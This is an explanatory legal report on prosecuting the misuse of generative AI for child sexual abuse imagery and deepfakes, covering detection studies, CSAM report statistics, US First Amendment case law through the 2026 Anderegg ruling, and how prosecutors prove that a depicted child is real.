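# Criminal offenses for AI misuse when synthetic and real content cannot be told apart

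## What a criminal offense must prove, and how synthetic content gets in the way

Generative AI systems produce images, video and speech from a written request or an existing picture. Most people use them legally, but some use them to make sexual images of children, fake nude images of people they know, or fake recordings that they pass off as genuine. Prosecutors can charge these people under a mix of old and new statutes, but many of the old ones were written when a photograph of a person required a real person in front of a camera. Those statutes require proof that a real person was harmed, or that the accused knew or intended something about the content. Such facts can be hard, and sometimes impossible, to prove when a generated image looks just like a photograph, so legislators are considering whether to keep requiring them.

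An *element* of an offense is a fact that the prosecution must prove to convict. To convict a diner of stealing an umbrella from a restaurant, for example, the prosecution must prove a forbidden act (she took the umbrella), certain circumstances (it belonged to somebody else, who had not agreed to part with it) and a mental element (she knew it was not hers and meant to keep it). It must prove each element beyond reasonable doubt, the highest standard of proof in law. The US Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires this standard.

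Strong proof of one element does not make up for weak proof of another. If the diner mistook the umbrella for her own, she is not guilty of theft, even though she took someone else's property in full view of the cameras. If police find her with an umbrella that nobody ever reports missing, the prosecution may be unable to prove that it belonged to someone else, in which case the charge fails even if her explanation is implausible. Prosecutors who have a sexual image but cannot find the person in it face much the same problem.

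Offenses differ in the state of mind they require. American lawyers mostly use four grades from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. The diner acts with *intent* (the Code calls it "purpose") if she is trying to keep somebody else's umbrella. She acts with *knowledge* if she is aware, or practically certain, that the umbrella is somebody else's. She is *reckless* if she realizes it may not be hers and takes it anyway, consciously running a serious risk for no good reason. She is *negligent* if she doesn't realize it may not be hers but a reasonable person would. A statute can set different grades for different elements. For example, it may punish a man who intends to send a file and is merely reckless about whether the person in it is a child. It can also require no mental state for an element, which is called strict liability.

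### Which fact goes missing

A *wholly synthetic image* shows no actual person, so prosecutors cannot point to a victim in it. This matters greatly in US law, where sexual images of children, called child pornography in statutes and child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by most specialists now, fall outside free-speech protection because making them harms a child. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, extends that reasoning to a generated image if it depicts an identifiable child or comes from a model trained on actual abuse images. Otherwise the image is probably protected unless it is obscene, which under the Supreme Court's *Miller* test means sexual material that is patently offensive and lacks serious value. The same picture can therefore support one charge, a different charge or none, depending on facts that nobody can see in it.

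A prosecutor who must prove that an image shows a real child cannot do so if the image was generated and the child does not exist. Even when the image is a photograph, the defendant may insist that a computer made it, or that he thought one had. Congress was worried about this second problem as early as 1996, when, as Pfefferkorn recounts, it found that better imaging technology was making it harder to prove that a picture involved actual children.

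An *altered image of a real person*, which US courts often call morphed, shows an identifiable person doing something they did not do. The victim can sometimes identify herself. NAAG, the US National Association of Attorneys General, describes a civil complaint from late 2025 in which a 16-year-old alleges that classmates used an app to turn Instagram photos of her at 14 into sexual images. A girl in her position can testify that the scene never took place, but not to the state of mind of the people who made or shared the picture. One classmate may want to humiliate her, another may want to get a laugh, and a third may forward the picture believing it is real. A statute that requires intent to cause distress covers the first classmate but may not cover the other two.

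You can't always tell by looking at an image whether it is wholly synthetic or altered. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British hotline that finds CSAM online and works to get it removed, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts have found generators that offenders had trained on pictures of known victims. An image of a seemingly invented child may therefore be a likeness of a real one.

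When a *fabricated recording is offered as true*, the doubt is about whether the event happened. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case, reported by Dazhong News, in which somebody submitted a photograph as evidence that a fire hazard was gone, but AI had erased two parked vehicles from it. A prosecutor would have to prove that the vehicles were still there and that whoever submitted the photograph knew it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) discusses similar reports of refund fraud, in which customers allegedly sent in AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods and the platforms could not tell whether AI had been used. Good fakes also help defendants incriminated by genuine recordings, who can now claim that the recording is synthetic (the *deepfake defense*) and leave the prosecution to prove otherwise.

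### How well people and software tell the difference

US federal law counts a generated image as *indistinguishable* from a photograph of a child if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual child. Researchers have measured how often viewers misjudge whether content is real. The tests below used material such as portraits, interviews, press photographs and damaged goods, so applying their results to abuse images requires inference.

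Tan and colleagues showed 136 lay adults 20 pictures each, half of them generated, of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. Participants judged 64.8% correctly. They accepted 34.6% of the fakes and rejected 35.8% of the genuine photographs, including more than half of the genuine receipts. Accuracy varied greatly by generator. People caught 93.0% of the images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% of those from Flux-2-Max, about what guessing would produce. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 web users averaged 54% on a set of 120 images that he had picked for difficulty.

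*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports a web experiment in which 1,664 people averaged 85.2% accuracy on portraits, well above the results of studies suggesting that people cannot tell real from synthetic content. The fakes came from two systems available in July 2025, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, and older generators and an easier subject probably explain most of the difference. Still, the result shows that people's ability to tell is not constant and depends on the date and the model.

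People also struggle to identify synthetic video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) had an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judge silent five-second clips of a person speaking. The volunteers recognized 76.0% of the real clips and 52.6% of the fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections. They identified 25.2% of the hardest generator's clips as fake, about the same as the 24.0% of real clips they wrongly called fake. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) tested 87 people on historical, film and nature scenes and found 60% accuracy overall, with 43% on clips generated from text alone and 64% on real footage. Clips animated from a still picture were the easiest fakes to identify in *Synthetic Realities*, at 79%, but among the hardest in *DF26*, which suggests that the technique matters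 less than the particular generator and subject.

The best measurement for voices is from March 2025. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners took a cloned voice for the same speaker as the original about 80% of the time and recognized a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Some generated faces seem more human to people than photographs of real faces, but *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) did not find the same effect for cloned voices.

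Frontier vision-language models, general AI models that accept pictures as well as text, now beat young adults at spotting generated portraits, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), although people's confidence is still the better guide to whether they are right. Fakes in circulation are harder to detect. Yu and colleagues ran 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or edited images, most of them from news reports, fact-checks and social posts, and 638 genuine photographs of related subjects. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing earns 50%. The best system, Gemini-3.8-Flash, reached 79.2%, and ten detectors built to find visual traces of generation averaged 58.0%. For 222 of the fakes (37%), at least three quarters of the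 detectors judged the image real. Small edits were the hardest to detect. In 17 of 20 pairs of an edited picture and its original, most detectors accepted both as real.

Detectors lose accuracy on fakes from generators that were not in their training data. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on a 2019 collection of face swaps. They scored each by the chance that it would rank a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The detector that scored highest on an earlier benchmark, at 94.3, scored 49.8 on clips from recent generators. The effect of retraining depended on which generator's clips were used. Another detector scored 93.1 or better on three of the four commercial systems after retraining on clips from one recent generator. Retraining it on a second generator's clips hardly changed its average score, and using a third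 generator's clips lowered it.

Compression and other ordinary processing do similar damage, and files that reach a court have often been through a messaging app or a social network. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, built a set of 1.43 million images with 42 generators. On the hardest fakes after processing, the best existing detector of the conventional kind scored 55.0 on the same scale, and the best one they retrained on their own data scored 75.2. Much of the loss came from detectors labeling genuine photographs as fake.

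A prosecutor who has to prove that a photograph is genuine would rely on a model's verdict of "real", which is less reliable than a verdict of "fake". Gemini-3.8-Flash caught 60.0% of the fakes in the test by Yu and colleagues and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the photographs. If half the pictures in a batch were fake, then at those rates about 97% of the pictures it flagged would be fake, but only about 71% of those it passed would be genuine, which is too low a rate to convict on. The four general-purpose models that Tan and colleagues tested were even more likely to pass pictures as genuine. They never called any of the 200 genuine photographs fake, and they missed more than half of the fakes, including 94% of those from Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

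### Evidence outside the image

All these tests measure what somebody can tell from the picture alone, but a court has other evidence. Tan and colleagues note that their experiment left out testimony, corroborating exhibits, the history between the parties, and the chain of custody, which is the record of who has held a piece of evidence. Yu and colleagues included an image in their benchmark as a fake only if a human reviewer could document its origin, for example through the creator's disclosure, the unedited original, or a published investigation. People had therefore established the origin of all 222 images that fooled most of the detectors. The benchmark can't show how many fakes leave no such trail, because the team excluded images whose origin it could not document.

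Investigators in a criminal case can look for the same sort of evidence. If the accused used a commercial service, the company may hold the prompts. A prompt is unusually good evidence because it shows both that the image is synthetic and what the user wanted. Chat logs can also be useful. In *United States v. Anderegg*, a Wisconsin man was prosecuted for producing and sharing obscene AI images of children. NAAG notes that Meta reported his Instagram direct messages, in which he had allegedly sent some of the images to a minor. Files sometimes contain data naming the software that produced them, though IWF cautions that this data is often missing. Programs that run on the user's own computer leave no records with a company, so the evidence is on the computer itself.

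In some cases, somebody recognizes the victim. Kerry Smith, chief executive of IWF, writes that its experts can often identify an image as synthetic only because they know the child in it and know that the scene never happened. Recognition can also establish that a child is real, and courts have settled ways of proving that. The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) counts more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM. In many of these cases, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, the offender was someone in the child's life.

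The remaining cases are fewer than the detection studies suggest, but they are not rare. For example, a man may have downloaded a file that somebody else made. He wrote no prompt and knows no more than the police do about where it came from, and nobody recognizes the child. Unless the file matches one that investigators already know, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the child is real or that he knew it.

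### How much synthetic abuse material there is

Counts of AI-generated CSAM are easy to misread. In 2025 the IWF's analysts judged 8,029 AI-made pictures and videos to be realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The total counts files, which came from 491 reports, and excludes 82 cartoons, drawings and other non-photographic images, which fall under a separate British statute. Of the files, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. The IWF attributes part of the change to where its analysts search and what the public reports, so the increase does not reliably measure growth in production. The total may also be too low. If analysts often need to recognize the child to know that an image is synthetic, they presumably count some synthetic images of unrecognized children as photographs.

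The American figures are far larger and measure something different. US companies must report suspected CSAM on their services to NCMEC's CyberTipline, which also takes reports from the public. The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which 1.5 million had some link to generative AI, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. In NCMEC's breakdown of the 1.5 million below, every figure except Amazon's is a minimum.

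| What the AI-linked reports of 2025 concerned | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| Material that Amazon AI Services found in training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that companies found in training data, Amazon's reports aside | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file without a text prompt | 145,000 |
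| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000 |
| Too little information to tell | 133,000 |

Bloomberg found that every Amazon report flagged a match with known abuse images of real victims, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), so none concerned synthetic images. Excluding Amazon's reports leaves about 400,000, the figure NAAG uses. Another version of the breakdown from NCMEC puts the unclassifiable reports at more than 200,000, and with that number the rows do add up to 1.5 million.

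The often-quoted 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" such material are the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. Only the 7,000, about one in two hundred of the larger headline number, clearly concern a person who made or held a synthetic abuse image. The 145,000 concern people who started from an existing CSAM file, so in many of those cases there may well be a real child to find. Companies are also poor at labeling the files they report. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff classified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated, while the companies had marked about 11,000.

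### What a legislature can do about a missing element

When prosecutors cannot prove an element of an offense, a legislature can respond in four ways. In the umbrella example, it can keep the element and help the police look for other proof, such as the owner or the security footage. It can replace the element with something easier to prove, and punish people for having umbrellas that look stolen. It can shift the burden to the diner to show where she got the umbrella, using either a *presumption*, a rule that allows or requires a jury to infer one fact from proof of another, or an *affirmative defense*, a fact that clears the accused but that the accused must raise and often prove. Or it can drop the element and punish her for walking out with an umbrella, whoever owns it.

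A legislature could make thieves easier to convict by replacing the requirement that the property belong to someone else, shifting the burden of proving it, or dropping it. Each change would also expose a person who bought an umbrella last week and threw away the receipt to conviction. How much of that risk a legislature should accept depends on why the offense includes the requirement. In theft, taking the umbrella is wrong only because it belongs to someone else. If the real child has the same place in the law on abuse images, the difficulty of proving that she exists is a poor reason to stop requiring a real child. If part of the wrong lies in the effects of the images once they circulate or in what people use them for, the legislature has more room to change the requirement.

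## Why some offenses require a real victim

American legislators cannot simply drop the requirement of a real child from their laws on abuse images, because it comes from the Constitution. The First Amendment protects pictures and films as well as words, and the Supreme Court defined the exception for sexual images of children in four decisions between 1969 and 2002. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, followed those decisions in August 2026 in a prosecution over AI images. Judge John Lee's opinion, reprinted in full in Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), reviews all four decisions.

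### Obscenity at home and the child in the photograph

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), a man had been convicted of possessing three reels of obscene film that police found in his house. States can ban the sale of obscene material, but the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, holding that a state may not dictate what a man reads or watches "alone in his own house." Georgia argued that obscenity harms the minds of the people who look at it, but the Court did not think this justified reaching into the home. The right is narrow because, as Lee notes, later decisions let the government stop people from selling obscene material, importing it for their own use or carrying it between states.

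In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law against promoting sexual performances by children under 16. A man had sold two films to an undercover officer, and New York's highest court had overturned his conviction because the law did not require obscenity and could reach medical and educational works. Most of Justice Byron White's reasons for the Court concerned the child on film. The film is a lasting record of the abuse, and the child suffers again as it circulates. Its sale gives people a financial motive to abuse more children, and shutting down the market may be the only practical way to stop them. White added that such films have very little value as expression. The ruling made CSAM its own category of unprotected speech, so prosecutors no longer had to prove obscenity.

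Clarence Osborne then argued that *Stanley* protected four photographs that police had found in his home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) the Court disagreed because Ohio was trying to destroy the market for abuse, whereas Georgia had tried to control what the owner thought. According to the opinion, Ohio told the Court that much of the trade had gone underground since *Ferber*, and 19 states had found it necessary to ban possession. The Court's official summary adds that a ban encourages owners to destroy pictures that may otherwise haunt the child for years. The Court also mentioned evidence that abusers use such pictures to draw other children into sexual activity. This reason applies even if the child in the picture is not real, and the government used it again in 2002 and in *Anderegg*.

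The Court still reversed Osborne's conviction, as the *First Amendment Encyclopedia* notes, because the trial judge had not told the jury about every element of the offense. The justices accepted that Ohio had very strong reasons to punish possession, but they required the state to prove every element.

### Images that involve no child

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 widened the federal definition of child pornography to cover any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, and any sexually explicit image promoted in a way that "conveys the impression" that it shows a minor. The definition included computer-made images and films with adult actors who looked young. Possession carried up to five years in prison for a first offense, and distribution up to 15. A trade association for the adult-film industry sued, along with the publisher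 of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer. Four federal appeals courts upheld the Act, but a fifth struck down these two provisions, leaving the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court sided with the challengers to the 1996 Act, which banned sexual images that appeared to show minors even if no real child was involved. Governments could already ban obscenity and child pornography made with real children, but Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for five justices, found that the Act reached beyond both categories. The images were not necessarily obscene, because the Act took no account of a work's value, and a single explicit scene in a film of *Romeo and Juliet* could make its owner a felon. They also differed from the films in *Ferber*, because a wholly synthetic image "records no crime and creates no victims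 by its production." Justice Byron White had suggested in *Ferber* that a director who needed such a scene could simulate it or cast an adult who looked younger, but the 1996 Act made those alternatives crimes too.

Kennedy did not rule on the provision covering altered images of real, identifiable children, which nobody in the case had challenged, as the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* noted at the time. He wrote that such images affect the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to *Ferber*. The victim the Constitution requires may therefore be a child whose school photograph somebody altered, even if nobody abused that child in front of a camera.

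### The argument from proof

The government also relied on Congress's worry about proof, and legislators repeat that argument now that generated images are indistinguishable from photographs. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Once computers can make images that look like photographs, any defendant can say that his pictures are synthetic, and jurors will have a reasonable doubt.
2. People who make and trade images of real abuse will therefore go free.
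3. If the law also bans images that merely look real, jurors no longer have to decide whether the child exists.
4. Synthetic images of this kind have little value, so society loses little by banning them.

Kennedy did not need to dispute these claims, because he held that they did not justify the ban. The government, he wrote, may not "suppress lawful speech as the means to suppress unlawful speech," and a protected picture does not lose its protection by resembling an unprotected one. Under the First Amendment, courts would rather let some unprotected speech go unpunished than silence protected speech. Criminal law similarly requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, even though some guilty people will be acquitted as a result.

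The government also had little evidence for its argument in 2002. Justice Clarence Thomas observed that it had not found any defendant who had won an acquittal by claiming that his images were computer-generated. He still thought the difficulty of proof was the government's best argument, and he voted against the Act only because the danger was speculative. He wrote that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that children were real, the government should be free to regulate synthetic images through a narrow law, perhaps one with a suitable affirmative defense. His reservation does not bind lower courts, because Kennedy had a majority without him.

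In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued that Congress did not have to wait for the harm to happen before acting. She agreed that the Act went too far when it covered films with adult actors, and that the link between synthetic images and actual abuse was too weak to strip them of First Amendment protection altogether. But she thought Congress could restrict protected speech if it had a compelling reason and drew the law narrowly. She considered protecting children a compelling reason, and included the risk that defendants would escape conviction by calling real images fake, though none had yet succeeded. To keep the law narrow, she would have read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from," which excludes cartoons and statues. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia joined this part of her opinion, and Rehnquist wrote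 separately that technology would soon make it "all but impossible" to enforce the laws on real images.

O'Connor and Kennedy were often arguing about different works. Kennedy's examples of valuable speech were *Romeo and Juliet*, *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, all of which use actors. O'Connor pointed out that the challengers had not named one wholly computer-generated work that showed minors engaged in sexual conduct and had serious value. Her criticism of the majority is fair if the question is how much valuable speech a ban limited to realistic synthetic images would suppress. It matters less to Kennedy's main point, which was that the government needs a reason to ban a category of speech, and resemblance to another category is not one.

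Kennedy's prediction about the market has not held up well either. The government said synthetic and real images circulated in the same market. Kennedy replied that if the two were interchangeable, the synthetic ones would drive out the real ones, since few people would risk prosecution for abusing a child when a computer could supply the picture. This assumes that people abuse children to obtain pictures. Many offenders presumably take pictures because they are already abusing a child, and a better image generator gives them no reason to stop. The many reports to NCMEC of users applying AI to existing abuse files also suggest that real material is still in circulation.

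### *United States v. Anderegg*

Congress responded to the 2002 decision with the PROTECT Act of 2003, which includes an offense for obscene images of minors that applies whether or not the minor exists. Prosecutors used it against Steven Anderegg, the man whose Instagram messages Meta had reported. They allege that he installed Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into images, on his laptop and used it to make hundreds of realistic sexual images of children. They charged him with producing the images, distributing them, transferring them to a minor under 16 and possessing them. The trial judge, James Peterson, dismissed the possession charge under *Stanley* and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026 a unanimous Seventh Circuit panel agreed with Peterson.

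The government conceded in *Anderegg* that the images did not depict an actual child and that it could not link them to one. Prosecutors had no trouble with proof in this case, since they knew where the images came from, partly from Anderegg's own messages explaining his method. When they argued that synthetic images make it hard to prove that a depicted child is real, they were asking the court to uphold this charge to help other prosecutions.

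Prosecutors first tried to keep the case outside *Stanley*. The offense requires a link to interstate commerce, which they planned to prove by showing that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and that he had downloaded Stable Diffusion from the internet. Lee replied that this requirement exists to give Congress the power to legislate and does not change the conduct being punished, which was possession at home. The films in *Stanley* had almost certainly crossed state lines as well. The government also argued that *Stanley* covers only obscene material about adults. Lee answered that the decision depended on where the films were, not on their content.

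That left the question in *Osborne*, whether the government had a reason strong enough to enter the home. It offered four.

| The government's argument | The Supreme Court's answer in 2002 | The Seventh Circuit's response in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offenders can use the images to groom children. | The government cannot ban speech fit for adults because somebody may show it to a child. | Offenders do groom children with obscene images, but the Supreme Court has rejected this argument. |
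| Viewing the images may make sexual activity with children seem normal. | A tendency to encourage crime is not enough without a much stronger and more direct link to abuse. | The government repeated its old argument and added no evidence of such a link. |
| A ban would shrink the market for images of real abuse. | If synthetic images were perfect substitutes, few people would take the risk of abusing real children. | The Supreme Court has already answered this. |
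| Prosecutors will struggle to prove that children are real, and police will waste time looking for children who do not exist. | The government may not ban lawful speech in order to reach unlawful speech. | Technology has changed, but the argument is identical. |

Lee admitted to "some misgivings" about this outcome. He wrote that appeals judges have to follow the Supreme Court, and cited its 2025 statement that precedents do not lapse "simply because technology has changed so dramatically."

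Two of Kennedy's answers fit less neatly than the opinion suggests. He addressed the difficulty of prosecuting people but did not discuss police time. His reply on proof was that the government may not suppress *lawful* speech, but the images in *Anderegg* were charged as obscene. The First Amendment protects a person who keeps obscenity at home, though not the obscenity itself, and *Stanley* allowed that compelling reasons might override that protection for some kinds of material. The Supreme Court could therefore uphold the possession offense without overruling *Free Speech Coalition*. Lee argues that reasons that were not compelling in 2002 do not become compelling because the government repeats them, and that is probably the safer reading for a lower court.

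### What the ruling protects

The court held that the government cannot punish Anderegg for possessing, in his home, obscene images that show no actual child. PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* similarly describes the images as "not depicting a particular child." The offense remains law because the court ruled only on its application to these facts. The decision binds federal courts in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin.

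Anderegg still faces the charges of production, distribution and transfer to a minor. Possessing images of real abuse at home is still a crime under *Osborne*, and the ruling does not affect the separate federal provision on altered images of identifiable children. Somebody who downloads obscene synthetic images may also be charged with receiving them. Lee distinguished *United States v. Whorley*, a 2008 decision of another appeals court, because it concerned moving obscene material through channels of commerce, not merely possessing it.

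A man who generates an obscene image on his own laptop and never shows it to anyone may keep it, but prosecutors can charge him with making it. The panel did not say whether *Stanley* also protects private production, because the appeal concerned only possession. If prosecutors can keep charging production, the ruling has little effect on cases where they can show who made the image. It matters more when they find a file whose origin they cannot trace, because possession may be the only conduct they can prove.

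### Whether wholly synthetic images have victims

Kennedy claimed only that producing a synthetic image creates no victims, which leaves open whether children suffer in some other way. Generative AI has also made his claim less certain than it was in 2002.

Image generators learn from existing pictures, and Lee's separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, mentions research that found hundreds of CSAM images in a major training dataset. Lee suggested that demand for synthetic images might therefore affect demand for real ones, which would bring back the concerns in *Osborne*. The government had not raised this. The market argument seems weak for general-purpose generators, because their developers collect pictures in bulk from the web and don't need to pay anyone for abuse. It is much stronger for generators that offenders have trained on pictures of known victims. Those children are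 in the position that *Ferber* describes, because people go on using the record of their abuse. A prosecutor who relied on this argument would still have to prove which pictures the generator was trained on, which may be no easier than proving that the child in an image is real.

The grooming argument has good evidence behind it. Lee cited three appeals court decisions in which offenders had used obscene images on the children they were grooming, and Congress found in 1996 that the danger is the same whether or not the child in the picture is real. In *Anderegg*, the alleged recipient was a minor. But the law can punish this directly, through the transfer charge. Kennedy made the general point in 2002 that people can misuse cartoons, video games and candy to lure children, and nobody would ban those. His comparison understates how useful obscene images are to an abuser, but he is right that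 the wrong lies in showing them to a child. Critics can reply that a transfer charge comes too late, after a child has seen the image, whereas a possession charge lets police act earlier.

Diverting police time to synthetic images harms children who have nothing to do with those images. The concurrence quotes NCMEC's position that synthetic images strain law enforcement and "impede identification of real child victims." A ban on possession at home would only partly solve this problem. Most reports to NCMEC concern files that somebody uploaded, sent or stored with a company, and sending such material remains a crime. Police would also still have to find out whether the child in a seized image exists, since a real child may need help. The ban would save prosecutors much more effort than it would save investigators.

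Whether viewing such images leads people to abuse children is the hardest of these questions, and Lee reviewed the research in a footnote and found it inconclusive. In a 2021 report, the US Sentencing Commission, which sets federal sentencing guidelines, found that 43.9% of possession offenders had engaged in aggravating conduct before or during the offense. That figure covers only people the police had caught, and it does not show that the images caused the conduct. In 2012 the Commission reported that most research does not find that viewing CSAM causes sex offenses in the absence of other risk factors. It also cited studies in which, among offenders judged to be low-risk, the frequency of pornography use did not predict reoffending. In a 2009 study, Kevin Williams and colleagues could not determine whether fantasies encourage the behavior, replay past behavior, or share a cause with it,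 such as a strong sex drive.

All of this research predates current image generators. It does little to help the government show the "significantly stronger, more direct connection" that *Free Speech Coalition* required, and it does not support the claim that synthetic images are harmless. Researchers would have to study people who use only synthetic material, who may be hard to find.

### Critics, defenders and the prospect of review

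Critics raised the practical objection as soon as the 2002 decision came out. Attorney General John Ashcroft said it made prosecutions "immeasurably more difficult" (Fox News, *Supreme Court Rejects Child Porn Law*). Recent critics focus on how much has changed since. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, Lyons (2026) argues that the 2002 justices could not have imagined AI-generated abuse images at today's scale and that their reasoning at least needs another look. The concurrence in *Anderegg* makes a similar point, quoting the predictions of Thomas and O'Connor and adding that, according to some experts, the day they feared may have arrived.

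Defenders of requiring a real victim start from what the offense punishes. Ann Brick, an ACLU lawyer, said in 2002 that the Act punished the expression of ideas when it could have punished the abuse of children. A Cato Institute review described the decision as a return to the traditional view that this material is illegal because real children suffer in its production. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Seventh Circuit Update Part 1* (2026) called *Anderegg* a "big defense win," and it is one, but the defenders' better argument is that the ruling takes little from the prosecution. Anderegg is accused of sending obscene images to a child, and he can still go to prison for that. The government lost the power to punish him additionally for having images on his laptop that depict no real person.

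Both camps could accept a clear answer from the Supreme Court. Lee's concurrence asked for guidance "if an appropriate case should arise," and Calvert (2026) argued in November, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also for the American Enterprise Institute, that the ruling shows that the Court needs to clarify the law. No petition for Supreme Court review in *Anderegg* appears to have been reported by early December 2026, though one may exist. The government normally has 90 days from the judgment to file. That period ended on November 23, but a justice can add up to 60 days, and a request for rehearing delays the start of the period. In *Free Speech Coalition*, the government obtained an extension and filed on the last permitted day, according to the Justice Department's brief.

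Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, did ask the Court in March to review another conviction under the same statute, that of Eddie Scott Seaton over a hand-drawn cartoon on his computer. His case concerned a different part of the statute, and a drawing that nobody could mistake for a photograph raises no problem of proof. *Anderegg* would be a better case for deciding whether *Stanley* covers realistic synthetic images, but not for testing the argument from proof, because the government has conceded that the children do not exist. Lee and Kolar also thought the record too thin to assess the effects of training data or the burden on police. The government would have to develop that evidence in another prosecution, ideally one in which it could not tell whether the child was real.

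## Proving that the person in an image is real

In *Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the government warned the Supreme Court that guilty people would go free if prosecutors had to prove that the children in abuse images were real. Federal prosecutors have had to prove it ever since, and there is little sign that they often fail. Slocum, who had recently prosecuted these cases at the Justice Department, wrote in *Virtual Child Pornography* (2004) that the government had been "very successful" in them since the decision. But some of the evidence behind that success is much less persuasive now that anyone can generate a realistic image.

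### How prosecutors have proved it

The simplest proof is a witness who knows the child. In *United States v. Marchand*, a federal case decided in New Jersey in 2004, eight of the images showed named children from the United States, England and Brazil whose abuse police had already investigated. Detectives from Brazil and Britain testified at the trial, according to Kreston's *Defeating the Virtual Defense in Child Pornography Cases*, a guide for prosecutors on answering the claim that images are synthetic. Few cases had such witnesses. Kreston notes that Interpol's database held 200,000 abuse images and that police had identified only 254 of the children in them.

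Investigators can also look for the picture in a database of known victims. In *United States v. Frabizio* (D. Mass. 2006), an FBI examiner described first comparing each seized image with NCMEC's collection and his own unit's reference file. If he found the child in either, he stopped, because nobody could then argue that the child was invented. The FBI's file holds pictures from before 1986, when publishers in several northern European countries could sell such material legally.

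Old magazines can help prove that a child in an image is real, even if nobody knows who the child is, because a picture printed before computers could draw a convincing person has to be a photograph. According to Quimbee's *United States v. Marchand*, the government traced 11 images in that case to magazines. A staple was visible in one of the images.

Pediatricians often testified too, commonly using the Tanner Scale, which estimates a person's stage of physical development from visible signs. This helps prove that the person in the picture looks like a child and not a young adult, but it is much weaker evidence that the person exists. The accused may also have said that the child was real, in a police interview or in messages to other collectors. Such statements can also help prove a separate element, that he knew the child was real.

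Prosecutors also choose which images to charge. A defendant may have hundreds of files, only three of which match a database, but the National District Attorneys Association (NDAA) points out that one image of a real child is enough to convict. Kreston advises prosecutors to choose images that leave jurors with no obvious doubt, and to use full-size images rather than thumbnails. This makes the conviction record look better than it would if prosecutors had to prove that every file showed a real child. The problem can return at sentencing, because the number of images may affect the punishment.

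### What the appeals courts required

In many cases, prosecutors could not identify the child or trace the image to an old magazine, so courts had to decide whether a jury could find that the children were real just by looking at the pictures. Four federal appeals courts allowed this within two years of *Free Speech Coalition*. In *United States v. Hall* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit upheld a conviction that predated the Supreme Court's decision because no reasonable jury could have thought the children were computer-generated. In *United States v. Deaton* (2003), the Eighth Circuit accepted a jury's finding that the children were real, even though the images were the only evidence of it. In *United States v. Kimler* (2003), the Tenth Circuit wrote that juries "are still capable of distinguishing between real and virtual images." The Fifth Circuit quoted that sentence in *United States v.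 Slanina* (2004) and held that the government did not need an expert to prove the children were real.

On appeal, judges ask only whether a reasonable jury could have found that the child was real, and they read the evidence in the government's favor. These decisions therefore do not establish that the juries were right. Where police had not identified the child, nobody could check whether the child was real.

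The First Circuit, which covers four New England states and Puerto Rico, briefly required more proof than the images themselves. David Hilton gave up his right to a jury, and in 2000 a judge convicted him under the law covering images that "appear to be" of minors. At trial, a pediatrician had used the Tanner Scale to estimate the ages of the children in the pictures. After *Free Speech Coalition*, Hilton argued that nobody had proved the children were real. In *United States v. Hilton* (2004), Judge Juan Torruella agreed and held that the government must always offer some evidence besides the images.

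The government replied that it had done so. It argued that because doctors developed the Tanner Scale by studying actual children, a pediatrician would apply it only to actual children. Torruella thought the opposite inference made more sense, because someone making a realistic picture of a child will try to get the signs of age right, so "those parameters will be mimicked by the virtual pornographer." His argument is stronger for today's generators, which learn what children look like from photographs of them.

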